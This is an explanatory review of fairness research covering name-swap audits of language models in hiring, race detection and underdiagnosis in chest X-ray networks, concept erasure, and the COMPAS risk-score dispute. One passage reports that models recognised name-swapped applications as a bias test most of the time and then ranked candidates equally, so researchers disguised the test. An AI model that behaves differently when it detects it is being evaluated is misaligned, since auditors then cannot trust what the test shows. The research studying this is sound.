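Studies from 2026 disagree about which groups language models favour. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) swapped names on Japanese CVs. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) varied names on invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used profiles from the same collection to test five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) stated each candidate's gender or race and varied the wording of the job advert.

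| Work | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Names | White names ahead by 2.12 points, men by 1.92 |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Names | Black names ahead by up to 3.01 points, women by up to 5.80, or no clear gap |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names | Black and female candidates ahead by up to 12 points in realistic contexts |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Japanese names | Women scored higher, clearly so in four of five models |
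| Morla and colleagues | Names | White men lowest where hiring showed an effect, by a small margin |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names | No difference that survived correction for 36 comparisons |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated gender or race | Women and non-White candidates lower under certain adverts |

Part of the disagreement is due to the age of the models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models less biased first overshot and then came closer to neutral. But their panel includes only one model from 2023, so it cannot show that other models of that time favoured White men.

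Kitahara and Yamaguchi's results differ most from the rest. Their six models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and rated how well a job suited a candidate rather than whether the employer should interview that person. Women scored lower for adverts with words such as "competitive", and non-White candidates scored lower for adverts with requirements such as "seamless cultural fit". A low score could reflect a lower assessment of the candidate or a prediction that the workplace would be unwelcoming. In either case, a job-recommendation service using these scores would hide the advert from the same people.

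Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is compatible with a slight preference for Black names, which scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale (interval 0.002 to 0.092). Their study used minimal prompts, so it did not repeat the conditions under which Karvonen and Marks found the largest gaps.

The same model can favour different groups in different decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them than for men with the same CV.

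Some apparent biases come from the test itself. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs, the selection rate for minority candidates was 0.39 times that for Anglo candidates. Most of the time, the models chose the CV that was listed first. Once the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

Morla and colleagues found a subtler error in an earlier draft of their work. They had divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores by the gap between two repeated runs, and reported the resulting ratio of roughly 2.4 as a substantial disparity. But six random numbers tend to spread out more than two do, so this ratio averages about 2.25 even with no bias.

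### What else a name signals

The main objection to name swaps is that a name signals more than race and sex. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that names can also suggest class and cultural background. First names also hint at age, because they go in and out of fashion. When Morla and colleagues asked models what the names in their study suggested, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social status they associated with a name varied with that race.

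Auditors can reduce this problem by stating other facts about the candidates. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in a pair the same age, education and work history, which left less for the model to infer about age or class from a name. Knowing which association causes the bias matters for choosing a remedy, since an edit aimed at race might leave a bias about class untouched. It arguably makes no difference to the applicant, who loses the interview because of a name in either case.

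Results might also depend on which names the auditor picks. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Three lists with few names in common changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.99. However, the effects of African American English had an average correlation of only 0.49 with those of other signals. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 19 models tended to overcorrect when judging hireability from names, while disadvantages for dialect persisted. It suggests that developers may have concentrated on the bias that is easiest to test, which could also explain the low correlation. A model that passes a name-swap test may therefore still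 mark down a cover letter for its dialect.

As with identity words in toxicity filters, swapping names does not reveal a penalty that applies equally to every name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included CVs with no name and found that some models scored CVs lower when they had any name, while others scored them higher.

Tests may also fail to predict behaviour in real use because models recognise them. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, then asked what the request had been for. The models described it in their own words as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they had ranked all four candidates equally in every case. The researchers therefore also mixed stronger and weaker applications so that no single request looked like a test, and the models then gave that description only 2% of the time. In hiring, these disguised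 rankings still showed no sign of the penalty that an earlier study had found in charitable aid. The data were precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending or medical triage.

Hiring systems often have several stages, and bias can enter before the final decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied the CV summaries that a language model may write for a recruiter or another program. Changing the candidate's name affected the summary's evaluative wording more than its facts. A test that swaps names only at the last stage, after the summaries have been written, would miss this effect.

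The public studies also test general-purpose models, while employers often buy finished products that outsiders cannot examine. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims over its screening tools. The claims allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. For race and gender, most name-swap tests of recent language models have found the opposite.

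## Chest X-ray models that can detect a patient's race

A chest X-ray doesn't show a patient's name, skin colour or hair, and radiologists generally assumed that nobody could tell race from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can do so with few mistakes. A year earlier, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had reported that diagnostic networks wrongly labelled Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. Such disparities could arise if diagnostic networks detect a patient's group and use it as a shortcut, and later tests support this explanation better for age than for race.

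### Predicting race from an image

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays collected in Boston (a public collection called MIMIC-CXR), at Stanford (CheXpert) and at Emory University in Atlanta. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that a network gives a random Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a random patient of another race. Guessing would score 0.5. The networks scored 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from the other two. They also scored 0.92 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

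The scores at other hospitals make it unlikely that the networks had merely learned one X-ray department's practices. The team tested other explanations by trying to predict race from each suspected cause alone.

| Information used instead of the image | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

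The networks still scored 0.94 on patients without any recorded disease, and 0.94 to 0.96 after the team clipped the brightest parts of the image to hide differences in bone density. These tests rule out the suspected causes only in the form hospitals record. Body-mass index, for example, is a single number, whereas an X-ray shows where a person carries fat. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which fits poorly with the other results. Balancing the diseases may have left too few images to learn from, or disease may account for more of the signal than the label test suggests.

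The networks could still detect race when the images were degraded. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4 × 4. It was 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. The team also used a filter that keeps fine texture and removes broad shapes. The radiologists on the team could not tell that the filtered images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still recognised race well.

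Heatmaps did not locate the signal because it runs through the entire image. No region stood out consistently, and when the team covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but never below 0.67. One square of a 3 × 3 grid was usually almost as informative as the whole image.

Part of the racial signal may come from how hospitals take the X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review later work in which Burns and colleagues predicted race from a count of the grey levels in an X-ray, with no information about shapes. They also cite a 2024 study by Lotter that found that technical settings, such as the angle of the view, were major contributors. Race is easier to detect in some kinds of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports accurate predictions of age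 and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but weak predictions of race. The race predictions did not carry over well to other hospitals and seemed to depend on known confounders.

### Patients wrongly declared healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and all three combined, which came to 707,626 images. One of the labels, "no finding", means that the patient has none of the listed diseases. They defined the underdiagnosis rate of a group s as

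P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, Y = 0),

where Ŷ = 1 is the answer "no finding" and Y = 0 means that the patient does have a listed disease. This is a false positive rate in which "positive" means healthy. If a hospital used such a network to sort its queue, these patients would wait longest.

In the Boston data, the network missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the network missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. In the NIH data, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and people over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and the sample included very few people over 80.

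Groups with more false all-clears had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a network that was simply less accurate on a group would make more errors of both kinds, so the pattern points to a systematic lean towards "healthy". The argument is sound, but such a lean can have several causes. If a group's scores for "healthy" are slightly higher for any reason, applying the same threshold to every group will produce this pattern.

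### What a probe can show

Gichoya and colleagues used a probe to test whether diagnostic networks had learned to detect race. They froze a network trained on diseases, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, and they warned that such networks might be using race in their diagnoses.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed why a network does not necessarily use race to predict disease just because a probe can read race from its features. Suppose a network computes two features, x₁ and x₂, and its disease score is x₁ + x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is positive for Black patients and negative for White patients, a probe can read race perfectly from the two features. But adding 1 to x₁ and subtracting 1 from x₂ can change the probe's answer without changing the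 disease score. The probe replaces the network's last layer, which determines how the features are combined into that score.

They then ran the same probe on four networks, two of which had never seen an X-ray during training.

| Network under the probe | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all CheXpert patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
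| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicts race as well from the features of a network trained on photographs of everyday things as from those of the disease network, even though the first network cannot have learned a link between race and lung disease. The result is therefore stronger evidence about X-rays than about diagnostic networks. A failed probe would have been informative, because a network's last layer cannot use information that its features do not contain. A network trained to predict race, sex and disease together scored about 0.17 higher on race than the probes of the disease network did.

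### Rebalancing the patients

Glocker and colleagues next examined whether the underdiagnosis gap came from the network or from the patients it was tested on. Black patients in these collections are younger on average, by two to five years in Boston and five to eight at Stanford, and networks underdiagnose younger patients more often. The team resampled the test sets with replacement so that the racial groups had equal sizes and similar ages and disease rates. The table gives underdiagnosis rates before and after resampling.

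| Patients | MIMIC-CXR, original | MIMIC-CXR, rebalanced | CheXpert, original | CheXpert, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Asian | 17% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Black | 25% | 21% | 23% | 20% |

The network stayed the same. If it had learned to predict "no finding" more often when it detected a Black patient, it should have kept doing so in the rebalanced sets, and most of the gap would have remained. A second check supports the same conclusion. A network trained at Stanford and tested in Boston had the same rates as the network trained in Boston, 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients.

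Rebalancing shows where a disparity probably comes from, but it does not correct the network's errors. The network still labeled a quarter of the diseased X-rays from Black patients in Boston as clear. The original figures are the better guide to how it would perform in a hospital.

The gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. Among the rebalanced CheXpert patients, the network missed 28% of effusions in Black patients and 22% in White patients. In Boston, it missed 20% and 15%, respectively. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that race explained the gap, but they saw a small shift in Black patients' effusion scores and caution that their methods could miss weak effects. In the same year, the team examined a large pretrained network in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. According to Sutariya and Petersen, its features differed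 more between racial groups.

### Changing how much a network encodes

A single probe score is hard to interpret, but comparing scores across different versions of a model can be useful. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring how strongly each version encodes an attribute and checking whether the fairness gap rises and falls with the strength of that encoding.

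In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on the Boston data, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. Networks that encoded age, race or sex more strongly had larger gaps in missed disease between the corresponding groups. For the "no finding" label, the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. It was 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung.

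This is the best evidence that diagnostic networks take demographic shortcuts. It is in tension with the rebalancing result, but both can be true. One part of a gap may come from the mix of patients and another may grow with encoding. For race and effusion, one of the pairs that Yang and colleagues single out, Glocker and colleagues also could not eliminate the gap. Still, the evidence is correlational. A training method that weakens encoding also changes other things about a network, any of which might narrow the gap.

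### Corrected models at other hospitals

Several of the training methods were corrections, including group DRO, which worked well on hair colour, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the main network's features, while the main network is trained to produce features that prevent this. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Both corrections could close that gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

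Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Accuracy carried over well, but fairness often did not. When the diagnosis was effusion and the attribute was age, the networks that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. But the correlation was negative for 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, meaning that networks with a smaller fairness gap in Boston tended to have a larger one elsewhere. For 3 more combinations, it was positive but weak.

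One network trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women there at practically the same rate. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate was 3.9 points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points between them that a developer could not have foreseen from the Stanford results.

A developer who cannot see the next hospital's data has to choose a network using the data at hand. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice, considering only networks whose overall accuracy was close to the best. Choosing the network whose features contain the least information about the patient's age, sex or race carried over better to other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap. Among the training methods, adversarial training left the smallest average gaps at other hospitals.

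This rule has less support for race than the size of the comparison suggests. The comparison covers 42 combinations of hospital, diagnosis and attribute, but only eight involve race, four of them jointly with sex. All eight come from one hospital, because CheXpert was the only outside dataset that recorded race. The published p-values are extremely small, but they come from comparing averages over repeated resamples of the same 42 combinations, so they overstate how certain the result is.

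### Removing race and measuring the loss

A more direct test is to delete an attribute from a network's features and see how much worse the diagnoses get. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 attributes and ten findings on the Boston data. They used six foundation models, which are large networks that other researchers have already trained for general use. Each turns an X-ray into an embedding e. The team fitted a linear regression that predicts e from an attribute a, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new linear classifier on the remainder:

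e′ = e − ê(a), dependence = AUC(e) − AUC(e′).

For a yes-or-no attribute the subtraction essentially moves both groups to the same average.

| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUC) | Diagnostic AUC lost when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The loss depended mainly on how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding. The odds ratio, which measures this association, accounted for about half of the variation in the loss. The attributes that were easiest to detect did not produce the largest losses. For age, which is easy to detect and is also associated with many diseases, the loss was 0.012.

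Removing race did not make the classifiers fairer either. The difference in AUC between the best- and worst-scoring racial groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), which are both associated with race, widened it to 0.079, because the classifiers lost useful information and their performance fell more for some groups than others. Part of the original difference may be noise, since the best and worst of four groups will differ by chance when some of the groups are small. Averaged over all findings, every group's AUC was between 0.752 and 0.767.

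The main weakness of this test is its reliance on AUC. Suppose a network adds 0.1 to the "no finding" score of every Black patient. Their scores keep the same ranking, so the AUC within the group doesn't change, but more of them cross the threshold and go untreated. Kim and colleagues also left the "no finding" label out of their study. Their result is good evidence that linear classifiers gain almost nothing from race, but it doesn't settle whether race affects who is wrongly labeled "no finding".

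### Linear concept erasure

The subtraction that Kim and colleagues used requires the race of every patient. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs these labels only while someone is fitting it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the edit in a form equivalent to

x′ = x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (x − μ).

Here x is the embedding of one image, μ is the average embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the embedding's numbers vary together. Working from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, then rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out. P keeps only the part that lies along the direction in which the groups' averages differ. The formula then undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part from x. An attribute with two values has at most one such direction, so an embedding of 768 numbers loses a single dimension.

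After the LEACE edit, the two groups have the same average on every number in the embeddings and on every weighted sum of those numbers, so no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower average loss than a constant guess, at least on the data used to fit the edit. Among edits of the same general form that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared change.

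LEACE's guarantee covers only averages. For example, a feature could be 0 for all men, −1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both sexes, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but squaring the feature separates men from women without error. A network with even one nonlinear layer can do the equivalent.

### Underdiagnosis after erasure

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, measured how LEACE affects underdiagnosis. They erased age, race and sex together from the CheXpert embeddings of two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and trained small nonlinear classifiers on what was left. The table shows how far each group's underdiagnosis rate exceeded that of the largest group, averaged over three runs.

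| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black (compared with White) | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

Erasure reduced the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 by 0.113 on BiomedCLIP (95% interval 0.073 to 0.153). For Black patients, the gap appeared to halve on BiomedCLIP, but the interval for the reduction included zero, and the gap hardly changed on RAD-DINO. The apparent reduction on BiomedCLIP might also be partly due to age, because the Black patients in CheXpert are younger and the erasure removed all three attributes at once. Patients over 80 went from slightly less underdiagnosis than the largest group (−0.027) to slightly more (+0.035) on BiomedCLIP. Diagnostic AUC fell by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO.

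The erasure was far from complete. On RAD-DINO, a linear probe's AUC for race dropped from 0.802 to 0.541, but a nonlinear probe still reached 0.666 for race and 0.994 for sex. After Kim and colleagues' own linear removal, a nonlinear probe still reached 0.91 for race. Askari and Golnari trained nonlinear classifiers, which could in principle have used the remaining information. They also did only three runs and fitted the eraser partly to the test patients, which a hospital could not do with patients it has yet to see.

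### Cropping the image to the lungs

A cruder approach is to alter the X-rays before giving them to the network. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks on four versions of X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Stanford. The alterations included masking, which blacks out everything beyond a margin around the lungs; cropping, which cuts the image to a rectangle containing the lungs; and contrast adjustment, which evens out brightness in small tiles.

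| Version | Race AUC | Diagnostic AUC | Difference in diagnostic AUC between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which made race harder to detect with almost no loss of accuracy. In the last column, however, encoding and fairness look only loosely linked. Masking hid race best but did not narrow the difference between groups, which contrast adjustment narrowed slightly without hiding race. These differences are small and reported without error margins. On new patients from Boston, none of the methods much changed how well a probe could detect race, and cropping slightly widened the gap between races.

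### What else could cause the gaps

Training rewards a network for using race only if race helps to predict the label. In the Boston data, 38% of X-rays of Black patients and 29% of X-rays of White patients are labelled "no finding", so knowing the patient's race changes the odds of that label by a factor of about 1.5. In the hair-colour example at the start, knowing the person's sex changed the odds by a factor of 96. For pleural effusion, the Boston figures are 16% for Black patients and 27% for White patients, a factor of about 1.9. A network that used this difference would miss more effusions in Black patients, as the real networks do. Differences in prevalence make the shortcut useful for prediction, so the two are not really competing explanations.

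Networks do rely on sex or race when it strongly predicts the diagnosis in their training data. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025), Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues showed that networks can tell sex and race from brain scans. They then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on data in which most patients with the disease were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, and tested them on data with the opposite pattern. Performance dropped sharply. The same experiment with race gave a smaller drop and weaker evidence, partly because the collection had only 85 Black participants and the team could not skew the data as far. These results come from deliberately lopsided data, and ordinary hospital data are much less lopsided.

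Errors in the labels are harder to rule out. Software extracted the labels for these hundreds of thousands of X-rays from radiologists' reports, and nobody re-examined the images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that no one had checked whether the software works equally well for every group. The reports may also be biased, since doctors underdiagnose some lung disease more often in Black patients. Suppose 1,000 Black patients are ill and doctors miss the disease in 100 of them. If a network labels 225 of the other 900 healthy, its measured underdiagnosis rate is 25%. If it has also learned to label the 100 missed patients healthy, the true rate is 32.5%. Neither rebalancing nor erasure can correct this, so someone would have to read the images again.

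Imaging practice is the least studied of these causes. If a hospital more often X-rays one group in bed with a portable machine, the angle of the image is related to both race and how ill the patient is. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still predict race when all the images came from a single machine or hospital location, so equipment does not fully explain the predictions. But Lotter, as the study's title states, reduced underdiagnosis bias by adjusting for how the images were taken, which does not require removing information about race from the network.

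### When erasing race could harm patients

Erasure can create a gap between groups where there was none. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B are ill, the groups are the same size, and a network gives ill patients an average score of 1 and healthy patients an average of 0 in both groups. Group A's overall average is then 0.5 and group B's is 0.2. Erasing this difference by moving both averages to the common average of 0.35 subtracts 0.15 from every score in A and adds 0.15 to every score in B. Ill patients now average 0.85 in A and 1.15 in B. With a single threshold, the program will miss more disease in group A, where disease is more common.

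*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure across all patients from a constraint applied separately to those with the same task label, here the ill and the healthy. The separate constraint would not have changed the scores in this example. The tabular experiment by Parikh and colleagues may be a real example of this problem, since forcing the representation to look alike for both groups widened the gap in error rates.

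Among the networks that Yang and colleagues trained, those with smaller gaps in error rates between racial groups tended to have larger differences in calibration for the "no finding" label, so the same score was a less reliable guide to illness in one group than in another. Yang and colleagues add that some attributes belong in a diagnosis. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for instance, so a network that could not use it would be worse. They think a network's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's causal effect on the disease. For race, that effect is mostly indirect, through things like income, and it may differ between cities and decades.

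## The COMPAS dispute: fairness criteria that cannot all hold

Yang and colleagues found a conflict between equal error rates and calibration in chest X-ray networks. The same conflict had become famous in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, computes the score from a questionnaire, without a neural network, but the argument over whether it was racially biased shaped the criteria that researchers now apply to networks. It also prompted proofs that a score can rarely satisfy all of those criteria.

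### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 1 to 4 ("low") as predictions that a person would not reoffend, and higher scores as predictions that they would. The percentages below are calculated from its published counts.

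| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated medium or high | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Rated medium or high, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Rated low, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those rated medium or high | 63.0% | 59.1% |

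Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high risk rating. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed this group and found that the odds of such a rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. Age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge explained only part of the gap, as the odds were still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for them.

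ProPublica also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its dataset. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, because each rate covers only people with the same outcome. But the rearrest rates in the table and the percentages in its last row are too high.

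Northpointe cited that last row in its reply. A medium or high rating was followed by rearrest about equally often in both races, so it meant roughly the same thing for both. Other researchers found the same for each score from 1 to 10. ProPublica answered that this was the viewpoint of the judges who use the score, and that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

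Neither side could show whether COMPAS relied on race or on a proxy for it. ProPublica reported that Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions and keeps the exact calculation secret. Outsiders could therefore argue only about disparities in the results.

### The criteria as formulas

Write Y = 1 if a person reoffends, S for the risk score, Ŷ = 1 if the score is above the cut-off for "high risk", and A for the person's group. Demographic parity requires the program to label equal shares of both groups high risk:

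P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

COMPAS clearly fails this, with 58.8% against 34.8%. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same risk in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for every score s.

A stricter version also requires the risk to equal the score, so that 30% of people who score 0.3 reoffend. ProPublica found that COMPAS violated equalised odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups. Equalised odds compares groups among people with the same outcome, calibration compares them among people with the same score, and demographic parity compares them among everyone.

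Northpointe's argument used predictive parity, a criterion related to calibration but coarser. It requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, to be the same in both groups. A calibrated score can fail this test if high-risk members of one group tend to score further above the cut-off than those of the other. A score can also be calibrated for race but not for sex. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women.

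### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's complaint and Northpointe's defence are connected by arithmetic. Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, the share who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, so the program correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders high risk. FPR is the false positive rate, so it wrongly labels N × (1 − p) × FPR of the others. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for each correct one:

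N(1 − p) × FPR = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, and in both groups the program has a PPV of 0.7 and misses 30% of reoffenders.

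| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Others labelled high risk | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate from the counts | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |
| The same rate from the identity | 1 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 0.300 | 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 0.129 |

The program is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's standard, and it gives the high-risk label to the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who won't reoffend is 2.3 times as likely to get that label in the group with more reoffenders as in the other group.

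The program can match the false positive rates only if the two groups differ in PPV or in the share of reoffenders it misses. It could keep the PPV at 0.7 and lower the false positive rate in the 50% group to 12.9%, but it would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders. Or it could raise the false positive rate in the 30% group to 30%. It would then label 210 reoffenders and 210 other people in that group high risk, so people labeled high risk would have a 50% chance of reoffending in that group and a 70% chance in the other.

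The identity also splits the COMPAS gap into three factors. On ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Multiplying 1.63 from the base rates, 0.85 from the slightly different PPVs and 1.38 from the false negative rates gives that ratio, so the base rates alone would have produced a large gap. The last factor arises because 72% of Black reoffenders scored above the cut-off, compared with 52% of white reoffenders. This difference isn't really a separate cause, since a group with generally higher scores will have a larger share of its members above any cut-off, including those who reoffend.

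### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not depend on a cut-off. They showed that three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: strict calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups.

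The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of those who do. With strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If reoffenders' average score, y, is 0.65 in both groups, then non-reoffenders' average score, x, must be 0.35 in the group with a 50% base rate and 0.15 in the group with a 30% base rate. The two groups can have the same x only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the score separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders without error.

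Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would meet them, but that score would be useless, and an informative score can still fail. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to a neural network's output.

Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. If each group's average score equals its base rate, groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that, when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity at every cut-off, equalised odds at every cut-off, and calibration. They trace the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test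 and found that the definitions conflicted.

Smola and Smola's main theorem is that no finite list of such criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, the model will fail some further criterion. That criterion can be based on any measurable difference between the groups, including one that nobody would call unfair, so failing it does not necessarily make the model unfair.

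### What each criterion protects

Judges need risk scores to be calibrated. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one race and 40% for another, judges would have a reason to take race into account when reading it, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. But a lender can easily discriminate with calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone and ignores their income and credit history. Suppose half the applicants in a mostly Black district have a 5% risk of default and the other half a 35% risk. The bank gives them all a score of 20%, which is accurate on average, and turns them all down because its limit is 15%. The score is calibrated if white applicants in the same district default equally often. Banks once did something similar, called redlining, which is now illegal.

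Equal error rates protect people who have done nothing to deserve a penalty. Chouldechova calculated that if a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average difference between the races among people who won't reoffend is that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the COMPAS rates and an extra 12 months for a high-risk label, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants in the same position.

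Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a false positive rate depends heavily on who is in the group. In their hypothetical example, a court detains 300 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 30%. Prosecutors then crack down on minor drug crimes that mostly involve Black people. This adds 500 low-risk defendants, and the court releases all of them. The rate falls to 300/1,500, or 20%, although the crackdown has put 500 more people through the courts and helped none of the original 300.

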